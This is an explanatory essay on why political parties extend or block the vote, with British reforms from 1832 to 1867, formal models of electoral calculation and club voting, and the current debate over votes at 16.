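# Partisan electoral calculation as a driver of suffrage reform

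## Who could vote, who decided, and why they might share the vote

The franchise, or suffrage, is the legal right to vote in public elections, and the term also covers the rules for who has that right. Enfranchising a group means giving it the vote, and disfranchising it means taking the vote away. Britain, the United States and many other countries widened the franchise in steps over a century or more, and political parties fought over most of the steps. One common explanation of the parties' behavior is electoral calculation, in which a party estimates how a change in who may vote would affect its chances of winning and supports or blocks the change accordingly.

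In *Women & the Vote*, the political scientist Dawn Langan Teele (2020) uses "limited male suffrage" for rules that let only some men vote and "manhood suffrage" for rules that let all men vote. Women have "equal suffrage" when they vote on the same terms as men, and a country has "universal suffrage" when all adults can vote. Equal suffrage can fall well short of universal suffrage. For decades, the United States let women vote on the same terms as men while its southern states kept most Black citizens of both sexes from voting.

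### The narrow electorate chooses the people who widen it

Changing the franchise normally takes a law, and people who already have the vote choose the legislators who pass it. *Democratizing from Within* (Basu, Boix and colleagues, 2022) starts its account of British reform with a parliament that amounts to a "committee of landlords", in the sociologist Barrington Moore's phrase. This parliament decides by majority vote how many people will choose the next one. In the United States, the Constitution of 1787 left the matter to the states, so state politicians mostly decided. In Switzerland, men decided in referendums whether women could vote.

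Each new voter makes every existing vote count for a little less, so people who already have the vote have a reason to oppose sharing it. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, point out that in the standard economic models of voting, an extension dilutes the elite's power over policy and leaves them worse off, so they should resist it. McConnaughy (2013), in *Bringing Politics Back In*, a chapter on how American states changed their electorates, adds that politicians have their own reason to resist, because a larger electorate brings more demands that a government must meet to stay in office.

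A reform that reduces existing voters' influence can still greatly benefit the politician they elected, though. Suppose a member of parliament (MP) wins a seat by 300 votes to 200, and a reform then adds 400 voters to the constituency. The 500 original voters are certain to shrink from the whole electorate to five ninths of it, but the effect on the MP depends on how the newcomers vote. If the original voters don't change their votes, the MP needs 151 of the 400 new votes to hold the seat. Winning 250 of them would double the MP's majority to 200, while winning only 100 would lose the seat.

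None of this makes extension inevitable. McConnaughy counts three of thirteen state constitutions that barred people of colour from voting in 1790, and twenty of twenty-six by 1840. Alexis de Tocqueville, writing about America in the 1830s, nevertheless believed that each concession would lead to the next until everyone could vote. Several states also gave the vote to immigrants who had declared that they intended to become citizens, but had largely taken it back by the 1920s. Any explanation of why politicians share the vote must also account for why they sometimes refused to share it or took it back.

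The puzzle arises only where some people already vote and parties already compete for them. Teele sorts the countries that gave women the vote into four groups. In about 44 percent, some men had the vote before women did. A conqueror or colonial power imposed women's suffrage on another 28 percent, 15 percent enfranchised men and women together, and 14 percent followed a mixed path, often after a dictatorship. Her electoral argument is about the first group, where the politicians who decided on suffrage, unlike colonial governors, could lose their seats.

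### The scale of the change in Britain

Britain is the usual test case, because its parliament widened the franchise several times without a revolution and left a detailed record of the votes. Basu and colleagues give the share of adult men who could vote after each major reform. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures, assuming that everyone who qualified under the old rules still qualified under the new ones.

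| Period | Adult men with the vote | Newcomers among male voters |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1832 reform | 11.8% | |
| After 1832 | 17.4% | about a third |
| After 1867 | 33% | just under half |
| After 1884 | about 55% | two fifths |
| After 1918 | all | just under half |

The 1918 Act also gave the vote to most women over 30. Before then, no woman could vote for parliament. An Act in 1928 gave younger women the vote on the same terms as men.

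A large influx of new voters would have worried an MP, and no party could ignore one as large as Britain's in 1867. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000) write in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the reform the House of Commons agreed to that year increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, which means 44 percent of voters were new.

These percentages are less precise than they look, though differences of a few points do not change the overall account. The historian Martin Spychal (2026), in *How many people could vote in the UK after the 1832 Reform Act?*, calculates that at most 16.6 percent of adult men in the United Kingdom were on the register at the 1847 election. The true figure was probably nearer 15 percent, because a man with property in several places could register in each of them. For 1885, LSE's *History of General Elections* puts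 the share of men still without a vote at about 40 percent, while the figures of Basu and colleagues imply 45 percent.

The variation from place to place matters more. In 1847 about one man in five could vote in England and one in thirteen in Ireland. In the Irish county of Mayo it was at most one in fifty, while in the English borough of Beverley it may have been more than half. Even the same rule had very different effects in different towns. The 1832 reform gave the borough vote to men who occupied property worth £10 a year in rent. Because rents were much higher in London than in the Midlands, this enfranchised up to 25 percent of men in Lambeth and 9 percent in Stoke. To predict how a new rule would affect its seats, a party therefore had to work through each constituency, since a small change in the threshold could enfranchise many people in one town and hardly anyone in another. That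 gave politicians plenty to bargain over once they agreed that some reform was coming.

### Four answers to the puzzle

Electoral advantage is one motive for sharing the vote. A party that expects a group's support has a reason to give that group the vote, and a stronger reason if it is in danger of losing without that support. McConnaughy quotes the political scientist V. O. Key, who thought that wherever people compete for power, some insiders "will hope for allies by the admission of their friends from without."

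Acemoglu and Robinson defend another explanation, that the rich shared the vote because they feared a revolt if they refused. In their account, promising the poor money would not have worked, because the poor had no reason to trust a promise that the rich could break once the danger had passed. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, told parliament that he meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution."

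Lizzeri and Persico think some existing voters were willing to share the vote because they wanted different policies. Politicians can win over a small electorate with favours to individuals, but favours get expensive as the electorate grows, so politicians turn to things that benefit everybody, such as sewers and clean water. Existing voters who were getting no favours therefore gain from a larger electorate.

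Finally, people who have the vote may share it because they come to believe that excluding others is wrong. Acemoglu and Robinson think changed values probably contributed to reform, but doubt they were the major factor in giving poor men the vote, because Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe long before many of the reforms. They do accept changed values as the main reason British women got the vote.

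These explanations partly concern different people. Fear of revolt and the wish for better policies are reasons for the existing electorate, or the upper class as a whole, to share the vote. Electoral advantage is a reason for a party or a single politician, and it can apply even when the change hurts the party's own supporters. Several explanations can be true of the same reform, and different ones may fit different groups. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, in *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), used data on suffrage rules around the world and concluded that the poorer classes won the vote by fighting for it, and that parties then treated votes for women as an instrument of electoral competition.

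### A strong claim and a weak one

The claim that parties extend the vote for advantage has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, parties extend the vote only to groups they expect to support them. In the weak form, expected support affects when a reform happens, whom it admits and on what terms, whatever else made reform possible.

A single party that freely enfranchised people it expected to vote for its opponents would refute the strong form. Several scholars think the record already rules it out. Acemoglu and Robinson read the British reform of 1867 as a case in which both parties believed that public pressure had made some extension unavoidable, and each tried to shape it so as to lose as little as possible. They interpret Sweden the same way. A Conservative government there conceded manhood suffrage for one chamber of parliament in the 1900s, but kept control of the other through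 rules that favoured taxpayers and gave some men several votes. A party in that position may enfranchise people even if it expects most of them to oppose it, because the alternative is a rival's bill. Basu and colleagues also reject expected votes as a sufficient explanation. They argue that British politicians extended the vote only when they had less to lose by including people than by continuing to exclude them.

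But the Conservatives in both stories were still making electoral calculations. The stories are evidence against the strong form and for the weak one.

The weak form can have the opposite problem of being too easy to satisfy. Almost any reform helps somebody, so a historian who looks for an advantage afterwards will usually find one. The weak form therefore needs to make specific predictions, for example that a party that blocked a reform will support it when it fears losing an election, or that reforms will tend to exclude people the governing party expects to vote against it. If the timing and terms of reform were the same whichever party held power and however the new voters were likely to vote, the weak form would be wrong too.

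### Why a motive is hard to prove

Politicians do not usually say that they are changing the electorate in order to win. In Britain, for example, the Labour government's Representation of the People Bill (2026) would extend the vote to 16- and 17-year-olds, about one and a half million people. According to the House of Lords Library, the government argues that this will strengthen democracy, and Keir Starmer argued during the 2024 election campaign that people old enough to work, pay tax and serve in the armed forces should be able to vote. Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative leader, said the change was "electorally helpful" to Labour. Angela Rayner, then deputy prime minister, denied "trying to rig votes for a particular party," as The Week's *Who stands to gain* reported. The accusation continued when the bill reached the House of Lords. *UK Government accused of gerrymandering over plans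 to lower voting age to 16* (Llewelyn, 2026) reported in November that critics were accusing the government of "gerrymandering the franchise," a term borrowed from drawing district boundaries to favour one party.

Labour may sincerely think that 16-year-olds deserve the vote and also expect to win most of their votes. The Liberal Democrats, the Greens and the Scottish and Welsh nationalists also supported lowering the voting age in their manifestos, but they too can hope to win young voters, so their support doesn't show whether the motive is principle or electoral advantage.

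Opponents of reform have reasons to be discreet too. Thoma and Emmenegger, in *Suffrage as a Party System Issue*, studied how Switzerland's Catholic Conservative Party handled the referendums of 1959 and 1971 on votes for women. The party at first sided with the opponents, but it avoided an official "no" and left women's anti-suffrage groups to argue against reform in public. By 1971 reform looked inevitable, and the party endorsed it, although many of its traditional voters were still opposed. The party's official positions therefore leave out most of the opposition and most of the calculation.

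Voting records are harder to fake than speeches, but the motives behind them can still be unclear. Basu and colleagues estimated from votes in the House of Commons that, from the 1840s to the 1910s, Liberal MPs wanted a male electorate more than 50 percentage points larger than Conservative MPs did. This gap could have arisen because Liberals expected the new voters to be Liberals or because they believed more strongly in a broad franchise. The informative cases are those in which a party's beliefs conflict with its electoral advantage, so that it has to give up one or the other.

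A party's electoral calculation depends on what it expected before the reform, and the way the new voters later voted doesn't show that. The Conservatives passed the 1867 reform and lost the election of 1868. Acemoglu and Robinson, who doubt that the party was after votes, concede that this defeat "does not prove" their point, since a party can gamble and lose. They put more weight on facts that the Conservatives could have known in advance, in particular that the Act would add far more voters in the towns than in the countryside, where the party was strong. This is better evidence, though it doesn't show how the party's leaders interpreted those facts. Winning with the new voters doesn't prove calculation either, since the party may never have counted on them. Przeworski makes a parallel point about policy. Studies of the United States and Switzerland found that welfare spending rose after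 women got the vote, but this is no evidence that the men who voted for women's suffrage wanted higher welfare spending.

Even with modern polling, forecasts of how new voters will vote can be unreliable. The Week quoted a BBC reporter who said there was too little polling of 16- and 17-year-olds to predict their votes with confidence, though young people generally lean left. The magazine added that giving them the vote could backfire on Labour if the Greens, a new hard-left party or Reform UK kept gaining ground. Victorian party managers had no polls. To show that a party acted on an expectation, a historian needs evidence from before the new voters voted, such as private letters, a local agent's estimate of who would qualify, or a clause that the party insisted on or struck out.

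*Conditional Enfranchisement* (Alarian and Zonszein, 2025) reports two survey experiments on whether noncitizens living in the United States should be able to vote in local elections. The experiments varied which party the noncitizens were expected to support. Both Republican and Democratic voters became more favourable when the noncitizens would side with their own party, and opposed the same policy when the noncitizens would side with the other one. This shows that partisan expectations can change opinions about who should vote. But the participants were ordinary voters with no seats to defend, so the result doesn't show how often such expectations have decided what a legislature did.

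## What a party must expect before it extends the vote

A party considering enfranchising a group has to guess how the group will vote. It can then use simple arithmetic to work out whether the expected vote is favourable enough.

Suppose the party trails its rival by m votes, and a reform would add a group that casts n votes. If a share s of these goes to the party and the rest to the rival, the party closes the gap by n(2s − 1). The reform may also annoy people who already vote for the party. If k of them switch to the rival, the party's margin falls by 2k, because each switch costs it one vote and gives the rival one. Its new margin is

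−m + n(2s − 1) − 2k

and the party wins if this is above zero, which means that

s > 1/2 + (m + 2k) / 2n

Suppose a party lost the last election by 520 votes to 480, and a reform would add 180 votes. If existing voters vote as before, the party needs more than 61.1 percent of the new votes to win. That means at least 111, because 110 would produce a tie at 590 each. If ten of its supporters switch to the other party, it needs more than 66.7 percent, or at least 121 votes. If those ten stay home instead, its deficit grows by half as much, and it needs more than 63.9 percent.

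So a party that is behind needs more than a bare majority of the new voters, and how much more depends on their number. The table holds the deficit at 40 votes and changes only the number of new votes.

| New votes | Share needed, no defections | Share needed, ten defections |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | impossible |
| 100 | 70% | 80% |
| 180 | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| 500 | 54% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 53% |

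A small group of new voters can save the party from defeat only if they support it almost unanimously, while a large group needs to favor it only slightly. But overestimating support reduces the party's margin more when the group is large. If the party's share of the group's vote is one percentage point lower than expected, its margin falls by about four votes when the group casts 180 votes, and by 20 when it casts 1,000.

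Wrong guesses matter much less to a party that is already losing. Suppose a party's agents think s is equally likely to be 35 or 75 percent. If the party trails by 40 votes, the reform turns a likely defeat into an even chance of winning. If it leads by 40, the reform would add 18 votes to its majority on average, but it would still be a bad bet, because the party would lose a seat it already held if s turned out to be 35 percent.

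This is the logic behind the argument that competition widens the franchise. In his textbook *Politics, Parties, and Pressure Groups*, V. O. Key wrote that "if competition for power prevails", some insiders will "invariably" hope to find friends outside. McConnaughy agrees that competition is the common driving force, and adds that a dominant party has no reason to risk an arrangement under which it keeps winning. She doesn't think competition is enough, though. Insiders who hope for outside allies may still fail to get a bill passed.

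### Seats, turnout, new parties and credit

The formula treats the country as one constituency, but most parties compete for seats. A party might contest three seats with 1,000 voters each, losing the first by 480 to 520, losing the second by 300 to 700, and winning the third by 700 to 300. A reform then adds 180 votes, three quarters of them for the party. If the new voters live in the first seat, the party gains it by 615 to 565. If they live in either of the others, only the size of the majority changes.

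The risk also depends on where the new voters live. McConnaughy describes a party with a rural base that sees urban immigrants as a potential voting bloc. If the immigrants support its rival instead, they do so mostly where the party had little to lose. She thinks uncertainty about new voters matters less when the politicians who enfranchise them will not face them at the polls, as with the northern Republicans who passed the Fifteenth Amendment.

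The party must also estimate turnout, because the formula counts votes and some newly enfranchised people will not vote. Suppose a reform enfranchises 300 people, of whom 200 prefer the party and 100 prefer its rival. If 55 percent of the party's sympathisers vote and 70 percent of the rival's do, the party wins the new votes by 110 to 70. That 61.1 percent share is only enough for a tie in the original example, even though the new group prefers the party by two to one.

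To avoid this, the party has to get its new supporters to the polls, which is expensive. McConnaughy treats this expense as the main standing reason parties rarely seek new voters. In the age of political machines, a larger electorate meant more supporters to pay off, and today it means more advertising. The party bears these costs whether or not the group proves loyal, so it needs to see a real possibility of gain before it starts.

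New voters may also attract a new party. Suppose the party extending the vote expects to get 130 of the 180 new votes and win by 610 to 570. If a third party takes 45 of those 130 votes, the party that extended the vote loses by 565 to 570, even though its rival has gained no votes. The Week warned of a similar risk, that 16-year-olds might vote Green instead of Labour.

A group may reward whichever party gave it the vote, so a party's share of the new votes can depend on who passes the reform. Suppose a party leads by 40 votes and expects to win 45 percent of 180 new votes if it passes the reform itself, but only 35 percent if its rival does. Without reform, it keeps its lead of 40. Its own reform would reduce the lead to 22, and its rival's would turn it into a deficit of 14. The party should block reform if it can. If it can't, it should pass the reform itself, even though it expects most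 of the new voters to vote for its rival.

### Strategic and programmatic enfranchisement

Corrine McConnaughy's theory adds to this calculation the legislature that has to pass the reform and the voters the party already has. She distinguishes strategic from programmatic enfranchisement. In strategic enfranchisement, a single party gives a group the vote because it expects the group to vote for it. In programmatic enfranchisement, politicians do so because existing voters or their organisations demand it. Both require information, an incentive and the capacity to act, but these mean different things in each case.

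A party considering strategic enfranchisement needs information that the group will vote as a bloc and reliably support it. Because the group has not yet voted, politicians rely on what they believe about it. McConnaughy thinks they look for a shared economic position and for leaders who can keep members loyal. Her example is Irish Catholic immigrants in the nineteenth-century United States, who had ties of class, culture and the Church to one another and to Irish Catholics who could already vote. Women looked much less promising because they belonged to every class and because many politicians expected a wife to vote as her husband did, if she voted at all.

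A party has an incentive to extend the vote when it is electorally vulnerable, which it may be if it won many seats narrowly or lost an important office such as a governorship. It has the capacity when it holds enough seats to pass the reform alone, since a rival that expects to lose by the change has no reason to help. In American states, this often meant two thirds of both chambers, sometimes in two successive sessions, because the voting rules were in the state constitution. Many states then required a referendum.

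McConnaughy thinks strategic enfranchisement is rare because these conditions seldom hold together. A party that fears losing usually controls far less than two thirds of both chambers. The Republicans after the Civil War were an exception, with huge majorities in Congress and close elections in many states. Even a party in that position needs a reliable bloc that a law can define, because a law can't grant the vote to people based on how they will use it.

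Her argument is strongest for the American states, whose rules she has in mind. Where a simple majority can change the franchise, however, a government with 51 percent of the seats can be both worried about the next election and able to act. It still has to keep its own members together, and in Britain it also had to get its bill through the House of Lords. But incentive and capacity conflict much less under such rules, so strategic enfranchisement should be more common than in the United States.

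Programmatic enfranchisement can happen even if nobody knows how the new group will vote. Suppose a party leads by 520 votes to 480, and 25 of its supporters will switch to the rival if it refuses to enfranchise women. Refusing would make it lose by 505 to 495. If it agrees, and the women's votes divide evenly, it keeps its lead of 40. In the formula, k is the number of supporters a party loses by extending the vote, but the supporters it would lose by refusing can be reason enough to extend it.

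The information politicians need in this case is a credible sign that organised voters care enough about suffrage to defect. The incentive is again vulnerability, but specifically to those voters. When unions want women to vote, legislators have reason to listen only if their districts have many union members. Capacity requires only that enough legislators feel this pressure, whichever parties they belong to, so no party has to control the legislature.

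According to McConnaughy, third parties are especially useful allies for suffrage advocates. Their vote totals show the major parties how many discontented voters they could win back. When the major parties hold nearly equal numbers of seats, a few third-party members can also block a chamber's business until they get concessions, for example by refusing to support either side's candidate for speaker.

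The two routes therefore call for different kinds of campaign. A group that hopes for strategic enfranchisement should show that it is large, united and loyal to one party, and mass demonstrations help with that. On the programmatic route, a small movement with money and political skill may do better, provided it uses them for its allies' causes as well as its own.

The two routes can be hard to tell apart afterwards. If the voters who demand suffrage nearly all support one party, only that party will feel threatened, and it may pass the reform alone. It would then look as if it had wanted the new votes. Expected votes can also matter in the programmatic route, though it is an organisation outside the party that calculates their value. McConnaughy notes that a labour union may campaign for wider suffrage partly because some of its members cannot vote, and the union would be more powerful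 if they could.

Her account of the legislative process also gives a reason to be careful about using legislators' votes as evidence. A politician can introduce a suffrage bill and vote for it while expecting it to die in committee or fail in a referendum. Party leaders can make failure more likely by holding the referendum at a low-turnout special election, wording the question confusingly, or putting it on the same ballot as a measure, such as prohibition, that brings out hostile voters. This lets them please supporters of reform and still keep the old electorate.

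### Admitting voters for the policy they want

*Partisan Competition, Growth and the Franchise*, by the economists Llavador and Oxoby (2004), offers a theory in which changing the electorate doesn't help a party win, whereas the parties discussed so far wanted votes in order to win. Key wrote of insiders who admit their "friends", and in this theory the friends are people who want the same economic policy as the insiders.

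In their model, the elite consists of landlords and capitalists, who always have the vote. The government can levy a tax and spend it on things that help industry, such as roads and schools. Landlords gain nothing from this, so they want no tax. Capitalists want some, and industrial workers want more than most capitalists do. Farm workers want less than industrial workers, and perhaps none. One party represents the landlords and another the capitalists. Both always promise what the median voter wants, meaning the voter in the middle when voters are ranked by the tax they prefer. Each party therefore wins half the time, whoever has the vote.

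The party in power can set the minimum income that a worker needs in order to vote, and so can choose who the median voter is. Industrial workers earn more than farm workers, so they qualify first as the minimum falls. Suppose a society of 100 people has 20 landlords, 25 capitalists, 20 industrial workers and 35 farm workers, and the farm workers want no tax.

| Who can vote | Voters | Median voter | Policy |
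|---|---|---|---|
| Landlords and capitalists | 45 | one of the capitalists who want least | low tax |
| The elite and industrial workers | 65 | the median capitalist | the tax that the capitalists' party wants |
| Everyone | 100 | a landlord or farm worker | no tax |

The capitalists' party should admit only the 20 industrial workers, who exactly balance the 20 landlords. The landlords' party does best by enfranchising everyone, and should never admit only the industrial workers, because the farm workers outnumber them and side with the landlords. If landlords had already outnumbered capitalists, their party could have got its preferred policy by keeping all workers out. Llavador and Oxoby conclude that liberals tend to support a limited franchise, while conservatives support either a very narrow one or a very wide one.

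The model offers an explanation for why conservatives sometimes extended the vote further than liberals did. In Germany, Otto von Bismarck promoted universal male suffrage because he expected peasants to be loyal to the king and obey their landlords. Chilean conservatives extended the vote to poorer farm workers in 1874. French conservatives instead passed a law in 1850 that cut the electorate by 62 percent. In the model, the electorate can also grow without reform, because rising wages lift workers over a fixed income requirement. In Swedish towns, the share of men who qualified rose from 21 percent to 45 percent between 1872 and 1908 under the same law.

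These cases fit the theory, but vote-seeking explains most of them equally well. A landlord who expects peasants to vote as he tells them can hope for both a conservative policy and a conservative victory. Llavador and Oxoby also cite J. C. Christensen, the Danish Liberal prime minister who froze electoral reform when he suspected that his party would not benefit, but this looks more like ordinary electoral calculation. The model separates the desire for a policy from the desire to win only because it fixes each party's chance of winning at one half.

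It also lets the governing party change the franchise on its own. If the 45 elite voters in the example could decide on the franchise directly, they would reject both reforms. The median voter already has the tax he wants, so he and the 22 voters on one side of him would outvote the other 22 on any proposal that would raise or lower it. Lageschulte and Nishimura (2026) prove in *Disenfranchisement in Spatial Voting Games* that no proposal to change the electorate can win a majority of the existing voters when people differ along a single line, policy follows the median voter, and voters care only about the immediate effect on policy. For the franchise to change in such a society, somebody other than the median voter must control the decision, or the voters must want something besides the policy.

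### Policy can move while vote shares stay put

Another weakness of the margin formula is that it holds s fixed. Once a group has the vote, both parties will try to win its support. If the rival changes its promises enough, the new votes may end up evenly divided, and the party that passed the reform will have no lasting electoral advantage, even though policy has changed.

*Electoral Competition with Targeted Voting Costs* (Judd, Sasso and Steel, 2024) studies how this happens when a law makes voting harder for one side. The question comes from the United States, where states have passed more than sixty restrictive voting laws since 2021. The political scientists Justin Grimmer and Eitan Hersh concluded in 2023 that such laws have small effects on turnout and almost no effect on which party gains.

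In the model, a left-wing and a right-wing party both care about policy, and citizens vote only if the parties' platforms differ enough to make it worth the trouble. Suppose a law makes voting harder for left-leaning citizens. Fewer of them would vote, so both parties move to the right. Some left-leaning moderates then return to the polls, because the right-wing party now looks worse to them and their own party has moved closer. Right-leaning moderates have less to fear from the left-wing party and are less pleased with their own, so some stay at home. These reactions offset much of the law's direct effect. In an earlier version of the model, each party's chance of winning did not change at all (Sasso and Judd 2022, *Electoral Competition with Voting Costs*).

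The same reasoning applies in reverse when voting becomes easier, and the effect on policy grows with the size of the group. Enfranchisement is a bigger change than a shorter queue or a new identity rule, but it should push the parties in the same direction. There is some evidence that policy responds. Judd and colleagues cite research by the economist Thomas Fujiwara, who linked easier voting technology to higher spending on health care.

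A party that cares only about office should therefore expect its advantage to last until its rival adapts. That may take a while, since a rival whose supporters are hostile to the new voters can't promise them whatever they want. A party that cares about policy can gain even if it wins no additional seats. The rival's adaptation makes it harder to judge a party's forecast from later elections, because an even split among the new voters may mean either that the party guessed wrong or that its rival moved towards them.

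### New voters help choose the next ones

People who get the vote also get a say in the next suffrage reform. A party may therefore like a group but still hesitate to enfranchise it because of whom that group would enfranchise in turn.

The economists Barberà, Maschler and Shalev use a simple model of a club to isolate this problem in *Voting for Voters*. The club lasts for a fixed number of rounds, nobody leaves, and any member can admit as many people as they like at the start of each round. Each member sees every other person as a friend or an enemy. In each round, a member gains one point for every friend in the club and loses slightly more than one for every enemy.

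A hypothetical club has one founder and two rounds of admissions. The founder has one friend outside the club, and that friend has three friends whom the founder dislikes. If the founder admits the friend in the first round, the friend admits the other three in the second, and the founder's payoff is about −1. If the founder waits until the last round, the friend cannot admit anyone, and the founder's payoff is 1. The founder therefore waits, despite wanting the friend in the club from the start.

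When there are several founders, they can abandon this caution. In one example from Barberà and colleagues, three founders each hesitate to admit their friends. One of them has four friends, who would bring in only three enemies, so he admits them at once. Two of those enemies are the people another founder was afraid of. Since they are now coming anyway, he admits his own friends too, and the last founder then has no reason to wait. The three finish with about −14, −10 and −2 points, whereas they would have had −5, −3 and 1 if they had all waited for the last round. The same could happen to parties that compete to enfranchise their own supporters, with each extension making the next one seem less damaging.

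A member may even admit an enemy on purpose. In another example, a founder wants to admit five friends, but each friend would then admit a newcomer whom the founder dislikes. The friends would hold back only if they expected the newcomers to quickly admit an outsider whom the friends dislike. The newcomers don't want to admit the outsider early, because the outsider would bring in a fourth kind of person, whom they can't stand. So the founder admits that fourth person at the beginning. The newcomers now have no reason to delay admitting the outsider, and the friends, foreseeing this, postpone their own invitations to the final round. The founder finishes with about 11 points instead of 4.

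A parliament considering suffrage reform faces a problem of commitment. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) illustrates it with an elite that rules an absolute monarchy. The elite would prefer a constitutional monarchy, because a more secure middle class would invest more and pay more tax. But the middle class would then have the power to introduce full democracy, which the elite likes least. Suppose the elite gets 2 points a year under absolutism, 3 under a constitution and 1 under democracy. Reform gives it 3 for one year and 1 every year after, while refusal gives it 2 every year. It refuses if it values next year more than half as much as this one. Both sides would prefer a lasting constitutional monarchy to absolutism, but the middle class can't credibly promise not to introduce democracy.

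The same thing can happen when members decide by majority vote. *Dynamic voting in clubs* (Roberts 2015, first circulated in 1999) models a club that people join in a fixed order and whose current members vote each year on its size. Suppose the club has 13 members and its median member would prefer 12. A club of 12 would have a different median member, who would cut it to 10 and keep it there. The current median member may therefore vote to stay at 13. An unchanged franchise is thus poor evidence that the people in charge are content with it, because they may want a small change but fear the large one that would follow.

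Yet countries did extend the vote, often several times. *Dynamic Enfranchisement* (Jack and Lagunoff, 2003) also models each year's median voter as able to hand power to a new one. In this model, however, people without the vote make choices that affect everyone else, such as how much to work or invest, or whether to join a revolt. The median voter gives up some power when the resulting improvement in those choices outweighs the loss. As in Acemoglu and Robinson's account, promising better policies is not enough. The more the median voter gains from better choices, the further the vote is extended. The new median voter then faces a similar decision, so the franchise can grow in uneven steps with long pauses between them.

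The number of members who must agree also affects who gets in. *Dynamics of Evolving Social Groups* (2016), by Alon, Feldman and colleagues, models a group in which two candidates apply in each round and every member votes for the one whose opinions are closer to their own. *How Many Freemasons Are There?* (2020) explains that if admission must be unanimous, then after many rounds the group can admit only people near one end of the range of opinion. When both candidates are closer to the middle, some members will prefer one and some the other, so neither gets in.

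Most of these models place people on a single line, and their tidier results depend on it. Roberts, for instance, can prove that his club always settles down and never cycles. Lageschulte and Nishimura show that, with two independent issues, majorities can keep replacing one electorate with another and eventually return to the original one.

The model also covers a group that cares about a new issue and joins a society already divided between left and right. Taking a neutral position in the middle leaves the group without protectors. If it pulls policy towards its own issue without favouring either side, everyone on the old left-right line prefers the policy they would get without it and votes to exclude it. The group can stay only if it moves far enough towards one side that this side would lose by its departure. The voters in this model look only one step ahead, and real parties may be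 more patient. Still, the result gives a group that wants to gain or keep the vote a reason to side with the left or the right, even though its main concern is a different issue.

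## How a Conservative minority government passed the 1867 Reform Act

The Conservative Party split in 1846 when its prime minister, Robert Peel, repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept grain prices high. For the next twenty years it held office only briefly and never with a majority. In April 1857 Benjamin Disraeli, who led the party in the House of Commons, wrote to Lord Derby, its overall leader, that the party was "now a corpse" and that a bold policy on parliamentary reform could revive it.

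The political scientist Iain McLean quotes the plan from the letter in *Successes and Failures of Benjamin Disraeli's Rhetoric and Heresthetics*. Disraeli wanted to reduce small boroughs, which were towns with their own MPs, to one MP each. He would give fifty seats to the counties, the areas outside the boroughs, where the Conservatives were strong. He complained that Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England who mostly voted Liberal, controlled many small boroughs. He would also give more householders the vote, but attach those who lived in the counties to a borough so that they could not vote in county elections.

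Derby preferred to wait, but after he became prime minister in 1858, his government prepared a bill along similar lines for the next year. It would have given tenants in the counties the vote at £10, the same threshold as in the boroughs. The most partisan clause concerned freeholders, men who owned property. Many freeholders with property in a town voted in the surrounding county, and the bill would have made them vote in the town instead. Derby called this the "keystone" of the measure.

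Suppose the farmers and villagers of a county favour the Conservatives by 2,000 votes to 1,700, and 800 town freeholders who also vote in the county favour the Liberals by 600 to 200. The Liberals win the county by 2,300 to 2,200. If the freeholders vote in the town instead, nobody gains or loses the vote, but the Conservatives win the county by 300 and the Liberals only increase their majority in a town they already held.

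Disraeli's letters to Conservative agents are direct evidence of electoral calculation. While the government was preparing the bill, he asked many of them how a lower voting qualification would affect the party's strength.

The Liberals could make the same electoral calculation. Lord John Russell, one of their leaders, moved a resolution that condemned the freeholder clause and also demanded a wider franchise in the boroughs. Radicals and cautious Liberals could both support the resolution, and their votes defeated the bill. Derby's government fell later that year.

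### The Liberal bill of 1866

Governments introduced six reform bills between 1852 and 1867, and only the last one passed. Robert Saunders argues in *Democracy and the Vote in British Politics, 1848-1867* (2011) that few MPs opposed all change by then. They disagreed about which change to make, because different schemes would produce very different electorates. They also wanted a "resting place", a rule they could defend when the next group asked for the vote.

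Lord Palmerston, the Liberal prime minister from 1859, had little interest in reform. After he died in October 1865, Russell succeeded him, and William Gladstone, the chancellor of the exchequer, introduced a reform bill in March 1866. It lowered the borough qualification from £10 a year in rent to £7. Gladstone defended the figure with hours of statistics and estimated that the change would give the vote to 156,000 men. Disraeli later objected that the £7 line rested on no principle, and that Gladstone had picked it because it admitted a number of working men he thought safe.

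The line would have excluded many poor households. In *Did the Extension of the Franchise Increase the Liberal Vote in Victorian Britain*, Berlinski and Dewan (2010) roughly estimate that in 1860 a household in the middle of the income distribution paid close to £8 a year in rent, and one a quarter of the way up paid a little over £6.

Some Liberals thought even this went too far. The radical MP John Bright nicknamed them the Adullamites, after the biblical cave where malcontents gathered around David. Their best speaker, Robert Lowe, argued that the poorest existing voters were already ignorant, drunken and open to bribes, so giving the vote to even poorer people would be folly. Disraeli let these Liberals propose hostile amendments and then had the Conservatives support them.

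The first amendment would have delayed the franchise bill until the government published its plan for redistributing seats. It failed by only five votes, with 35 Liberals supporting it. The government then produced the plan anyway, which gave every MP whose seat was to disappear a personal reason to oppose reform.

The decisive amendment, which looked like a technicality, replaced the rent of a property with its rateable value, the figure that parishes used for local taxes. Each parish calculated this by deducting a percentage of its own choosing from the rent for repairs and insurance. Janice Carlisle's *On the Second Reform Act, 1867* reports that the deductions within the city of Exeter ranged from 15 to 50 percent. To reach a rateable value of £7, a man there would have needed to pay a little over £8 in rent in one parish and £14 in another. The change would have kept out about 60,000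 of the men Gladstone wanted to enfranchise. On 18 June 1866 the Commons passed the amendment by 315 votes to 304, with the help of 44 Liberals, and the government resigned.

### A new government in the same House

Derby formed a minority government without a general election, and the Adullamites refused to join it. At the end of July, Disraeli suggested taking up the Liberal bill where it had stopped, with the borough franchise set at a rateable value of £6. He told Derby that they could pass this quickly and that it would "cut the ground entirely from under Gladstone." Derby preferred a set of general resolutions. He thought that if MPs first committed themselves to principles, the radicals would find it harder to propose changes without offending moderate Liberals. In November, Disraeli predicted that the debate on the resolutions would probably break up the Liberal Party.

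These letters are full of calculation, but the passages McLean quotes are about votes in the Commons and contain no estimate of how newly enfranchised men would vote.

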